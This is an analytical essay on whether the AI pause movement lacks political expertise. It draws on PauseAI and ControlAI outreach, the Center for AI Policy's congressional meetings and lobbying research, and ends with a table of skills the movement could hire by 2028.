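PauseAI's Australian chapter shows what people without this background can do. One of its founding directors, a maths teacher with no political connections, began writing to politicians in early 2025. The teacher found that direct, individual contact worked, largely because hardly anyone better connected was trying it. The teacher conceded that fifty people close to politicians would do far more good, but those people were not making the calls.

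Another director, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, an aide said that advanced AI was outside the politician's area and that the politician could do nothing about it. The director, a volunteer with little training or material to draw on, called the performance "woeful" and left demoralised.

The chapter has since made this much easier. Volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies. An experienced member can join a newcomer's first meeting, talk it over afterwards, or go in their place, whichever state the politician represents. New volunteers also learn that making contact matters more than a perfect letter. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn to get and handle meetings within about a year, but it isn't evidence that the meetings changed policy. The chapter is still working out how to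 measure its effect, and neither director reports a changed vote.

ControlAI has done the same thing with paid staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, these supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruitment sped up. García Martínez says briefing has to be learned through practice. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation of the danger to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now suggests next steps much earlier.

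In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. About three people did most of the work, and nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already signed did so afterwards. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month, compared with fewer than four for Zero Hour, a British climate campaign that has been collecting politicians' support for a bill since 2020. The comparison comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on the draft. Signing a general statement is also easier than backing a particular bill.

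Experiments suggest that contact from constituents can affect votes. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive calls supporting a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. No rich industry was fighting that bill, so the effect on a vote about AI would probably be smaller.

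Amateurs also tend to meet less senior people. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), working with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. When the request described the members as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. A count of meetings is therefore of little use without a record of who attended.

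### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes do not think PauseAI has to master every skill itself. They borrow a division of labour from Bill Moyer, an American organiser who argued in *Doing Democracy* (2001) that a lasting movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens make the concern respectable. They include scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and ordinary people who treat the danger as a normal thing to worry about.
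- Organisers, whom Moyer called change agents, turn that concern into groups and coalitions. PauseAI sees this as its job.
- Reformers work inside institutions, drafting policy and briefing politicians, as MIRI and ControlAI do.
- Rebels force the subject onto the agenda through defiance. Stop AI's blockades are a clear example.

Moyer thought movements stall when nobody fills one of these roles, or when one role crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes treat his scheme as a rule of thumb. It makes sense for a small organisation, since someone who is good at organising volunteers may be a poor lawyer.

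The danger is that no one knows enough about every area of expertise to combine them. Suppose a committee chairman offers a strict limit on training in return for overriding state laws. MIRI could judge whether the limit is tight enough, PauseAI US could judge whether its members would accept the trade, and a former congressional aide could judge whether the chairman can deliver the votes. Someone would have to combine those answers within days and speak for everyone. Green-Lowe reports that congressional staff often asked what another group thought of a proposal because they wanted to know whether it could pass.

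A reader of da Rui and Fournes's account made a similar point about the civil rights movement. Its leaders were well known, so politicians knew whom to call to find out which concessions would end the protests and win the movement's support. PauseAI has something like this in Germany, where one of the chapter's leaders is its main contact for politicians and works closely with ControlAI. The two groups attended an event at the German parliament together in 2026.

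Relations are worse in the United States. In 2026 an AI safety advocate complained publicly that Holly Elmore's personal attacks on people at other organisations made it hard to work with PauseAI US. A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore's practice of confronting people who join AI companies. Whoever is right, such distrust will make it hard for allies to negotiate together at short notice.

Some professionals would rather keep amateurs out. One compared AI policy to a football match in which a beginner from a casual league drags down a trained team. A supporter of a pause replied that nobody on the trained team was trying to score. Both complaints have some truth. A clumsy meeting can make an office less willing to see the next visitor, and the Center for AI Policy's professionals did not ask for what the pause movement wants.

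### The case that expertise would not have helped

The rival explanation is that even Washington's most experienced lobbyists could not have removed the movement's main obstacles: very rich opponents, a long series of veto points, and a president who believed that slowing down meant losing to China.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues provide the best general evidence for this view in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They randomly chose 98 issues that groups were lobbying on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years around the turn of the century. On about six in ten issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, it usually changed a lot.

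Money made surprisingly little difference. The richer side won only about half the time, partly because most sides included both rich and poor groups, so neither had a large advantage. Defending the status quo helped much more. Defenders only had to raise doubts about a proposal's cost or feasibility, then wait for Congress to lose interest. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, so wealthy interests may already have most of what they want when a new one begins. AI companies are in that position now, because they can train models without anyone's permission.

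Expertise seems to have helped more than money. The side that employed more former officials as lobbyists won roughly six times out of ten, and the side with more high-ranking allies in government won nearly eight times out of ten. But officials may prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win, and experienced lobbyists can choose their clients, so the lobbyists and allies may not explain all of these wins.

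*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a reason why expertise has limits. It argues that lobbyists spend most of their time helping legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and advice on tactics. A lobbyist can make a friendly senator far more productive but can do little with a hostile one. In 2026, the pause movement had a few committed allies, none of whom controlled a chamber or a key committee.

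Leicht reached a similar conclusion about AI safety in early 2025. Politicians give priority to a demand if voters will reward them for it, if their party has adopted it, or if it requires so little sacrifice that both parties can pass it quietly. AI safety had none of these advantages at the time, and a pause would still require about the largest sacrifice a campaigner could ask for.

Lobbying skill is worth less when one veto point is almost certain to block a bill. A bill that has to pass five veto points, with an even chance at each, would become law about 3% of the time. If better lobbying raised each chance to 60%, the total would rise to about 8%, which would be well worth paying for. But if one of the five is a president with only a 2% chance of signing, whatever the lobbyists do, raising the other four chances from 50% to 60% would still double the bill's prospects, but only from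 about 0.13% to 0.26%.

### Testing the two explanations

The Center for AI Policy is the most direct test of what hiring professionals can do. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, and several invited it to propose additions to the annual defence and spending bills. None of the three edited bills passed, even though the Center had asked for much less than a pause. This shows that hiring professionals can get campaigners access and some influence over drafting, but that neither is enough to get a law passed.

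The group's results cannot show that expertise is useless, because it had its full team for only a few months and worked mostly with a Congress that passed unusually few laws. According to the former employee, it also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members over disagreements about direction. With more time and better management, the same lobbyists might have achieved more.

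The AI industry's attempt to block state laws in 2025 is a better test of the structural explanation, because its supporters had nearly everything the pause movement lacks, including hundreds of lobbyists, a friendly president and the chairman of the relevant Senate committee. They still lost in the Senate, so even the industry's political expertise was not enough to change existing law. But its experts did get the proposal through the House and onto the Senate floor, much further than any proposal for a pause has got.

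The company chiefs' failure to get a slowdown in September 2026 shows that access to a president does not amount to influence over him. It shows less about political skill, since Amodei and Altman are not professional politicians. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that people close to the White House and Congress had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. A more skilful messenger might have got a better hearing, but probably no one could have got a binding halt from a president who wanted "full speed ahead" (Oliphant, 2026, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*).

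Yet the same president had briefly banned two Anthropic models in June, though no voter movement had demanded it. One AI safety researcher concluded that a person in touch with the White House has far more leverage than a crowd. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that if one official can impose a ban overnight, another can lift it just as quickly. The episode is the best recent evidence that knowledge of agencies and security officials matters, because the administration acted quickly once it saw a threat that fitted its own priorities. It also shows the limits of such knowledge, since a two-week ban on two products falls far short of a lasting limit on training.

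ControlAI's British campaign shows that amateurs can gain access, but mainly to people without much power. Over fifteen months, British ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's comparison. In March 2026, ControlAI's supporters in the House of Commons proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but two months later the House had still not considered it.

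Another British campaign suggests what skilled campaigners can achieve when political conditions are favourable. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began asking for a law that would bind the government to cut carbon emissions, which no country had at the time. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, 10 to 20 of whom worked on Parliament. But the main parties were also competing to look green, most people already accepted the problem, and the government could pass its bill without persuading a separately elected president. The case shows that expertise and public pressure can together win a binding law, but not which of them did more or whether either would have worked in Washington.

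The missed chance that best fits the expertise explanation came in spring 2023, before AI safety became a party issue and the industry built its super PACs. Green-Lowe thinks advocates wasted it because they had neither a concrete bill nor a network to support one. In Britain, advocates reached Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and helped win a government institute for testing AI and an international summit. Even there they did not get a binding limit on companies, so better preparation in Washington might have won a testing agency or a reporting law, but probably not a pause.

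On this evidence, missing expertise explains only a small part of why there is no binding pause. It explains much more of the movement's failure to win smaller gains, such as a Republican sponsor for a limited halt or stricter terms in a voluntary agreement. Those gains might have put more inspectors, allies and information in place before the next crisis.

### Which skills the movement could get by 2028

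Campaigners could fill some of these gaps quickly. The times in the table are rough estimates for a group that has money and hires well.

| Skill | Quickest source | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and procedure | Former committee lawyers | A few months |
| Members and their staff | Former aides from both parties | Six months to a year |
| Party and donor networks | Senior campaign operatives | Two years or more |
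| Agency practice | Former officials, and fellowships that place people in government | One to two years |
| Diplomacy | Former negotiators for the text, scientists for contacts in China | A year for the text, much longer for trust |
| Field organising | Training by experienced organisers | Months for one organiser, years for a national base |

Teaching a political professional about AI is probably faster than teaching an AI researcher politics. Someone familiar with the field told the former Center for AI Policy employee that a successor would need a leader with a record of changing policy in Washington or shaping public opinion, who could learn the subject in a few months. Basic lobbying takes less time. ethanelasky estimates that a newcomer needs several hours to read the relevant bills, write a short memo and talk to a local representative's technology aide. Aides often write the bills,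 and many want to hear from people who understand the technology.

Contacts are harder to buy because they lose value when people change jobs. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as the knowledge. Former Democratic aides will be especially useful once Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but a pause bill would also need Republican votes, so a group would need contacts in both parties.

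A reputation takes even longer to build. Leicht thinks a new political group needs a track record, senior staff whom people in Washington already trust, and time to test its messages. A group that starts in early 2027 could be ready for the 2028 election, but it would have little time to recover from a bad hire.

Hiring experienced people would cost little by the standards of AI. Six of them at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.2 million a year, twice what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Persuading several governments would cost far more. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who run ControlAI, estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that it would need about $50 million a year for a real chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence within a few years. Their own organisation would receive the money, and nobody has tested whether results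 would grow with the budget.

Political professionals may also talk the movement out of demanding a pause. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that mentioning a pause to congressional staff brought "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting, so the Center for AI Policy promoted mandatory audits instead. About sixteen months later, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that included a pause. British staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred parliamentarians then did. Experienced people know what has been possible so far, so they are good at judging this month's vote but less reliable about what politicians will accept after an alarming year. A pause group that hires them would do well to let them choose the tactics but decide its central demand itself.
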